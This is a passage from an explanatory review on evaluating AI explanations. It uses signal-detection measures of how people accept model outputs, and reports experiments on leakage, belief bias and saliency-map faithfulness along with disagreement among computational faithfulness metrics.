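| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Persuasive | 85% | 61% | 0.76 | −0.66 |
| Informative | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |

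For the officers without explanations, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(40%) is −0.25, so their sensitivity, the difference between the unrounded values, is 0.78. The persuasive explanation makes the officers much more willing to accept but leaves sensitivity almost unchanged. The informative explanation nearly doubles sensitivity and hardly affects their willingness to accept.

If an experiment recorded only acceptance of right outputs, the persuasive explanation would rank first. To calculate sensitivity, researchers also need enough wrong outputs to estimate F.

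### When persuasion looks like help

The share of correct decisions depends on how often the model is right. If this happens with probability p, the share is

$$pH+(1-p)(1-F)$$

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | 65% |
| Persuasive | 76% | 62% |
| Informative | 79% | 78% |

The persuasive explanation seems to improve decisions by eight points with the better model, nearly matching the informative one, but it harms decisions with the worse model. The officers respond to explanations in exactly the same way in both cases.

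The persuasive explanation beats no explanation whenever the model is right more than about 58 per cent of the time. Above about 88 per cent, it also beats the informative explanation, because there are few errors to catch. An officer who accepted every output of the 80 per cent model without reading anything would be right 80 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any of the three groups.

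According to the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more of an AI's advice helps people when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can hurt them when it is less accurate. If the two are about equally accurate, it is best to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the advice.

Costs matter as well. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common each kind of case is, on sensitivity, and on what the different outcomes are worth. In the notation used here, with k as the cost of accepting a wrong output divided by the cost of rejecting a right one, it is

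$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{k(1-p)}{p}\right)$$

Suppose an officer has a sensitivity of 0.78 and the model is right 80 per cent of the time. If wrong acceptances and wrong refusals are equally bad (k = 1), the best threshold is about −1.78. At that threshold the officer accepts nearly everything, including about 92 per cent of the wrong outputs. If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best threshold is 0.

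Persuasion turns from a benefit into a harm, even for the better model, when each right output the officers reject counts as one unit and each wrong output they accept counts as four. The total per 100 decisions is then 56 without explanations, about 61 with persuasive explanations and 36 with informative ones.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses another measure, *false trust*, defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Participants in the experiment had a stake in judging the answers correctly. False trust was very high when explanations argued only for the AI's answer, and lowest when they gave points for and against it. This result is encouraging for two-sided explanations.

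But false trust also depends on more than sensitivity. In the loan example, the persuasive explanation produces 15 per cent false trust with the better model and 42 per cent with the worse one. False trust can also fall because people become warier. With a model that is right half the time, it is 36 per cent for officers without explanations. If they raised their threshold and accepted only 46 per cent of right outputs and 19 per cent of wrong ones, it would fall to 29 per cent, though they would be no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A two-sided explanation might reduce false trust by improving sensitivity or by making people warier, so an evaluator should report the acceptance rates for both right and wrong outputs.

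### Faithful text, readier acceptance

The remaining task in Lukassen and colleagues' experiments provides real acceptance rates. Judges decided whether each electricity forecast was reliable. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers falsified the household's past consumption, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, and reran the forecasting model. The prose accurately described the resulting attributions but presented them as if nothing were wrong.

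| | Reliable forecasts accepted | Unreliable forecasts accepted | Sensitivity | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prose | 95.0% | 70.0% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| With prose | 98.3% | 85.0% | 1.09 | −1.58 |

With the prose, the judges flagged only half as many unreliable forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that it reduced the judges' ability to identify them, but the sensitivities calculated from the paper's figures are almost equal with and without the prose. The more likely explanation is that the judges became more willing to accept every forecast. Their accuracy rose for reliable forecasts and fell for unreliable ones, as expected if they had lowered their threshold for accepting forecasts.

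With equal numbers of reliable and unreliable forecasts, the share of correct decisions fell from 62.5 to 56.7 per cent. If only one forecast in twenty had been unreliable, the same acceptance rates would have raised that share from about 92 to 94 per cent. A company that tested the prose on ordinary forecasts might therefore conclude that it helped.

The text in this task was faithful to the attributions, but it made the judges accept more errors. An explanation can therefore describe a model correctly and still be persuasive in a harmful way. It is unknown whether the text would affect people the same way.

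The misinformation warnings with "more false" bars may have done the reverse and made people readier to reject any news item, true or false.

### Assumptions behind the calculation

The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong outputs vary equally, as in the basic model that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses. If wrong outputs vary more in how convincing they are, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity. A single pair of acceptance rates can't test this assumption, but researchers can test it by asking people how confident they are in each decision and calculating H and F at several levels of confidence.

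Extreme rates cause another problem. If someone accepts all ten right outputs, H is 100 per cent and z(H) is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or about 95 per cent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. Rates close to 100 per cent also make estimates of sensitivity imprecise. The figure of 98.3 per cent for the electricity forecasts depends on only four rejections in 240 judgements, so small differences in sensitivity there mean little.

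Sample size matters even with moderate rates. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs for each kind of explanation, the 95 per cent margin of error on a difference between two sensitivities is about 0.5 in the loan example. That is small enough to detect the informative explanation's gain of 0.74, but too large to show that the persuasive explanation has no effect on sensitivity, because a real gain or loss of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. The margin is wider when the same few people supply all the judgements, since their answers aren't independent.

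Combining data from people with different thresholds can distort the estimate of sensitivity. Suppose one officer accepts 90 per cent of right outputs and 61 per cent of wrong ones, and a more cautious colleague accepts 39 and 10 per cent. Each has a sensitivity of about 1.0. Their combined rates are 64.5 and 35.5 per cent, which give a sensitivity of 0.74. Researchers should therefore estimate sensitivity for each person or use a statistical model that allows thresholds to differ.

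The researchers also have to know which outputs are right. They can check Eurovision results and whether borrowers repaid past loans, but when a lender refused an application, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

Even a precise estimate of sensitivity doesn't measure faithfulness. The imaginary system of random highlights described earlier would increase sensitivity without being faithful. A faithful explanation can also leave sensitivity unchanged if the officer can't tell whether the model's reasons are good. To find out whether an explanation has taught people how the model works, researchers need to ask them about the model's behaviour, for example through forward simulation.

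## Do more faithful explanations produce better understanding?

Forward simulation lets researchers compare what people learn from more and less faithful explanations. The experiments only partly support the intuitive view that an accurate account of a model teaches more than an inaccurate one.

### Predicting the model

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) describe a questionnaire about a neural network that detects students who "game" a maths tutoring program, for example by guessing their way to the answers. The questionnaire uses both forward simulation, where people predict the model's output, and counterfactual simulation, where they say what change to the input would alter that output.

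The input is a grid with 24 rows, one for each feature, and five columns for five consecutive actions by a student. The explanation is a set of smaller grids showing the patterns that the network associates with gaming. In forward simulation, people decide whether the network would flag the five actions and which pattern matches them. In counterfactual simulation, they choose the one change that would alter the network's answer, from options such as adding feature 7 to the second action.

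According to Pinto and Paquette, a high score is evidence both that the explanation is faithful and that people understood it. A low score is harder to interpret because the explanation could be unfaithful or people could have failed to understand it. They also warn that if a model is simple enough, people can succeed without knowing what the features mean or what the model is for. For example, someone could match the patterns in the grids without knowing that the patterns have anything to do with students.

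### When the explanation gives away the answer

"The lender refused your application because of your debt" states the model's output as well as a reason for it, so any reader can predict the refusal, even if the model ignored the debt. This *leakage* makes an explanation look informative in a forward simulation test when it only gives the result. Counterfactual simulation has the same problem if the explanation names a change that would reverse the decision.

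Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure for natural-language explanations that deals with this. It measures how much explanations help an observer predict the model's output, while controlling for how far they give the output away. One way to make such an adjustment is to check whether the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. If so, the explanation leaks. The evaluator then calculates the gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and gives the two gains equal weight:

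$$\text{adjusted gain}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_{\text{leak}}+G_{\text{no leak}})$$

Each gain, G, is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation minus the accuracy with the input alone. Suppose the gain is 36 points for explanations that leak and 4 points for the rest. The ordinary average gain is 32.8 points if 90 out of 100 explanations leak, and 20 if only 50 do. The adjusted gain is 20 in both cases because it weights the two groups equally, so a developer can't improve it just by writing more explanations that leak. It still includes the 36 points, so an evaluator should also report the 4 points separately.

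Hase and colleagues used a language model as the observer and checked this choice in two experiments with people. They also found that training models to write explanations that help with prediction, with a penalty for leakage, can improve the adjusted score.

Researchers can also hide the explanations during the test, so that people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for new inputs without them. An explanation that only states the result doesn't help here, because it contains nothing that applies to the next case. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used this design and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model that used tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped with counterfactual simulation. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how helpful they were.

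González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, object to hiding the explanations because the test would then differ from the training. They also think people would need more examples than an experiment can offer to learn the model's behaviour, and would fall back on their own beliefs if they couldn't learn it. They prefer to keep the explanation visible but limit it, in their case to ten highlighted words. This reduces leakage but may not remove it, since the answer could be among the ten words.

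### Readers who already know the answer

*Belief bias* is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe instead of by its logic. Suppose someone argues that no animals can fly and that birds are animals, so no birds can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

In forward simulation, people can predict a model's outputs from their own beliefs instead of from the explanation. If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, a person who knows all the answers can predict 90 per cent of its outputs without looking at the highlighting. An explanation method tested only on good models may therefore get credit for what people already knew.

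González and colleagues tested this with models that find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. One control was a deliberately bad model, trained to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears. The other was a set of adversarial passages, each with an added sentence that misleads models but not people. In both cases, a person who simply answers the question will often fail to predict the model's answer.

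The 123 participants marked the words they expected the model to choose, then saw its real answer. Some had no explanation. Others saw highlighting from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or from integrated gradients, which add up such measurements between a reference input and the real one. The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer, leaving out their first 15 questions as practice:

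| | No explanation | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Bad model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Bad model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

An evaluator who ran only the usual test, in the top row, would choose integrated gradients. But with the bad model, plain gradients did better by 11 and 9 points. People who had no explanation for the bad model gave the correct answer to the ordinary question 48 per cent of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. They kept answering the questions themselves, even though they saw the model's choice after each one.

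In a second experiment, 48 people compared the highlighting from two models and chose the model they thought was better. When they compared the good model with the bad one, they were right 89 per cent of the time with plain gradients and 95 per cent with integrated gradients. When they compared the good model with a mediocre one, they were still right 85 per cent of the time with plain gradients, but 52 per cent with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. In half of the comments on integrated gradients in this comparison, people said the highlighted words seemed irrelevant.

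The reversals are a good reason to test explanations on more than one model, but belief bias may not be their only cause. The bad model's answer was always a single word that also appeared in the question, so it may have been easier to find among ten highlighted words with one method than with the other.

The same applies to the lender's model that ignores debt and takes off 20 points for forms sent after midnight. If all the late applicants in a test had large debts and all the daytime applicants had small ones, the false explanation about debt would lead to the same predictions as the true one about time. The test needs late applicants with small debts and daytime applicants with large ones.

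### Highlighting that is wrong by a known amount

González and colleagues also suggest using invented subjects that nobody has beliefs about. Earlier researchers had asked people about recipes and medicines for aliens. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used curves with no subject, which let them control exactly how faithful each explanation was.

Each curve had 200 points and rose and fell at random. The researchers added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each curve. A simple rule, presented as an AI system, put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. Because the random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of about the same size, people could hardly find the added one without help.

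The explanation was a saliency map laid over the curve. In the most faithful version, the highlighting covered the added peak or valley, with some noise to make it look like the output of a real attribution method. For less faithful versions, the researchers kept the general appearance of the highlighting but moved it to one side, so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right place. At 70 per cent, it covered 21 of the 30 important points and nine unimportant ones next to them.

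The map stayed visible during the test, but it didn't reveal the answer. It showed people where to look, and the location was unrelated to the class, so they still had to notice whether the curve went up or down there.

Two hundred people with university degrees took part, each with one level of faithfulness. They predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback after each, then of another 20 without feedback. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The differences in the table come from unrounded averages:

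| Highlighting in the right place | People | Correct in the test | Difference from fully correct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Less faithful explanations therefore reduced people's ability to predict the system when faithfulness was 70 or 55 per cent. The result for 85 per cent is inconclusive because the interval includes both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. The loss grew by 8.1 points (1.9 to 14.2) between 85 and 70 per cent, but there was no clear difference between 70 and 55 per cent.

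Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors hardly matter. But people with 70 per cent maps were already within five points of chance, so their accuracy could hardly fall further, and a steady decline that stopped at chance would produce much the same results.

With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. When the maps were only 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The misplaced highlighting seems to have lowered the average by reducing the number of people who worked out how to predict the system, rather than by making everyone slightly worse.

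Highlighting with 70 per cent of its area in the right place was almost useless. Participants had no reason to suspect that it was slightly off, so they had no reason to look to either side. The misplaced highlighting may have contained too little information, or it may have drawn attention away from the right part of the curve, as a focusing effect would. The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether poor highlighting is worse than none.

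### Good predictions and wrong reasons

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked people what pattern they thought the system used. Fourteen of the 51 people with fully correct maps named the peaks or valleys, as did 17 of the 51 with maps that were 85 per cent correct. Only four people did so at 70 per cent, and two at 55 per cent.

Many people who predicted well couldn't name the rule. Of the 23 who did well with fully correct maps, 12 named it, nine described something else, such as a trend, and two found no pattern. Some may have learned which shapes went with which class without being able to put it into words. Others may have found a different rule that usually gave the same answers. A high score in forward simulation therefore doesn't guarantee that someone could tell an applicant why the model refused them.

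Conversely, of the 17 people who named the rule with 85 per cent maps, nine got fewer than 16 curves right. Some of their answers were very short, and a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct even if the person understood little.

People also rated the explanations and their own understanding. With fully correct maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the system worked. With maps that were 70 per cent correct, 40 per cent still agreed, as did 37 per cent with maps that were 55 per cent correct, although their predictions with both were barely better than guesses. Correlations between the ratings and the accuracy of people's predictions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct maps and were mostly close to zero with the others.

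If this pattern holds, an evaluator can learn about people's understanding from their ratings only when the explanation is already known to be right. But the pattern may partly reflect how little people's skill varied. If everyone guessed on 20 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The standard deviations at 70 and 55 per cent were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so people in these groups hardly differed in real skill, and there was little for the ratings to correlate with. Low variation doesn't explain the results as well for the 85 per cent group, where some people did well and most correlations were still near zero. With about 50 people in each group, however, every correlation has a margin of error of almost 0.3, and the researchers present this analysis as exploratory.

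### What invented data costs

Because the curves weren't about anything in the real world, people couldn't use what they knew about loans, dogs or diseases to guess the answer. The researchers also knew exactly what determined each output, which nobody knows for a large real model.

However, the experiment leaves out much of what makes real explanations difficult. The system followed one simple rule about one part of the curve, while a real model may combine hundreds of features. The only errors in the experiment's explanations were sideways shifts in the highlighting, but real attribution methods may also miss a feature altogether or always favour one kind of feature. A map with 85 per cent of its highlighting in the right place also doesn't correspond to any particular score on the usual tests of faithfulness, so developers can't use the results to decide how good a score needs to be.

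Prior knowledge can also help people outside the laboratory. A doctor might notice that a map highlights the wrong organ and ignore the map. The simulated system was always right about the curves, so a map that faithfully described the system was also accurate about the task. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a faithful explanation describes a bad rule, such as a deduction for sending a form after midnight.

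### Where to look and what to see

Experiments with real models and real attribution methods are less encouraging. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of 723 who passed their checks. Participants saw an image classifier's decisions in each of three tasks. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox.

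People studied five images with the classifier's answers and predicted its answers for seven new ones, then did this twice more. Some saw saliency maps while studying. The researchers hid the maps during the tests so that they couldn't reveal the classifier's answers. As a placebo, one control group saw maps that showed what stands out visually in each image and were unrelated to the classifier.

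The table shows people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of those who had no maps, averaged over the three tests. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

| Source of the map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last test on huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for those who had seen no maps. The maps also helped with the leaves, but none of the six methods helped with the foxes. The husky and leaf results weaken González and colleagues' objection to hiding explanations, since people learned something useful from only 15 images. However, they only had to choose between two classes, which is much easier than finding an answer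 in a passage.

Colin and colleagues then measured faithfulness by deleting the most highlighted pixels and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Methods that did better on this test weren't more useful to people, and some of the least useful methods were among the best on it. The researchers suggest that too much attention to faithfulness could make explanations less useful. That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of six methods, which also differ in how complicated and sharp their maps look. Any of these differences could hide a benefit of faithfulness, and the deletion test may not measure faithfulness well.

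They offer a more convincing explanation for the foxes. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. A person who learns that the ears mattered still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to pointed ears or wide ones. This matters little when the highlighted area contains snow for one class and grass for the other, but a lot when both classes have similar ears. In the data, maps helped less when the areas highlighted for the two classes looked more alike. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people similarly had to work out what mattered about the highlighted parts of curves, and more than half of them did poorly even when the highlighting was in exactly the right place.

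### Three methods and no overall winner

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, people's performance and computational metrics in one experiment. They showed 166 people, mostly graduates in information technology, maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three images with maps, then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

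| | Grad-CAM | LIME | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 21.3 points | 20.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 40% | 39% |
| Best score on seven metrics | 2 | 1 | 4 |

People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM. They also made fewer wrong predictions with it than with LIME, though the difference between Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation wasn't significant. All these gains were small. Ratings of satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between methods, so they couldn't have identified the most helpful one.

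Guided backpropagation did best on the metrics, including two of the three that measure faithfulness, but it failed the random-weights check that Sarpong and Commey report. A developer who relied on these metrics could have chosen a method whose maps depend little on what the model has learned.

Kares and colleagues also looked at whether people did better on the classes where a method's maps had better faithfulness scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for LIME and guided backpropagation. Better scores on another faithfulness metric, which adds pixels back instead of removing them, went with worse estimates for LIME. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, so one or two unusual classes could have produced either result.

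These results are compatible with the experiment with curves. Baer et al. changed faithfulness by a large, known amount and kept everything else the same. Colin et al. and Kares et al. compared existing methods, whose faithfulness may differ too little for the metrics to detect or for people to use.

### Could computational tests replace readers?

If people bring beliefs and biases to every test, a developer might prefer to measure faithfulness by computer and leave readers out. That would require a reliable test of faithfulness, but the tests can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example with three common criteria:

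- *Infidelity* compares the attributions with what happens to the model's score when the input changes. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall in the score when the model keeps only the features that the explanation names as important. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score when the model loses those features. Higher is better.

In the example, a model uses four features and gives a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign four attributions, and each names the two features with the largest ones:

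| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But the features interact, so when the model has only features 1 and 2, its score is 1. The pair in the middle row gives a score of 7 on its own, the highest of the three. Removing the pair in the bottom row lowers the score the most, to 1.

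Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different things, and that none is a failed version of another. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a list of important features can be read as several. It could mean that the model needs these features, that they are enough to produce the result, or that changing each one would have a certain effect. Each criterion tests a different claim, so an evaluator has to choose one that fits the explanation's purpose.

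They apply this to credit in the United States, where a lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries.

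Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking the reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but could omit other reasons. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting only one, so neither would appear in the notice.

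The four-feature example is artificial and can't show how often the criteria disagree about real models. Some disagreement also comes from faults in the measurements, such as the strange inputs created by deleting features. But the argument is a serious objection to evaluating explanations without readers. A computational test can keep readers' biases out of the score, but someone still has to choose which claim to test. If applicants take "principal reasons" to mean the things they should fix, a notice can pass a test of some other claim and still mislead them. Researchers have to ask applicants how they interpret the phrase.

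### Matching the test to the question

The designs answer different questions, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another:

| Design | What a good result can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation with the explanation visible | People can work out the output with its help | That it did more than give the output away |
| Forward simulation with the explanation hidden | People learned something that applies to new cases | That they learned the model's own rule |
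| Counterfactual simulation | People know what would change a particular output | That they can predict other outputs |
| Explanations with known errors | The errors caused any loss of understanding | That real methods make errors of that kind |
| Comparison of real methods | One method helps people more on that task | That faithfulness is the reason |
| Computational metric | The explanation passes a test of one claim about the model | That readers understand it to make that claim |

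A bad result in a test with people is hard to interpret because the explanation may be false, the format confusing or the task too hard. Giving one group explanations that are known to be correct helps to separate these causes. If a lender's staff can't predict the scores of even a simple formula from a bar chart that describes it exactly, a more faithful chart of a complex model is unlikely to help them.
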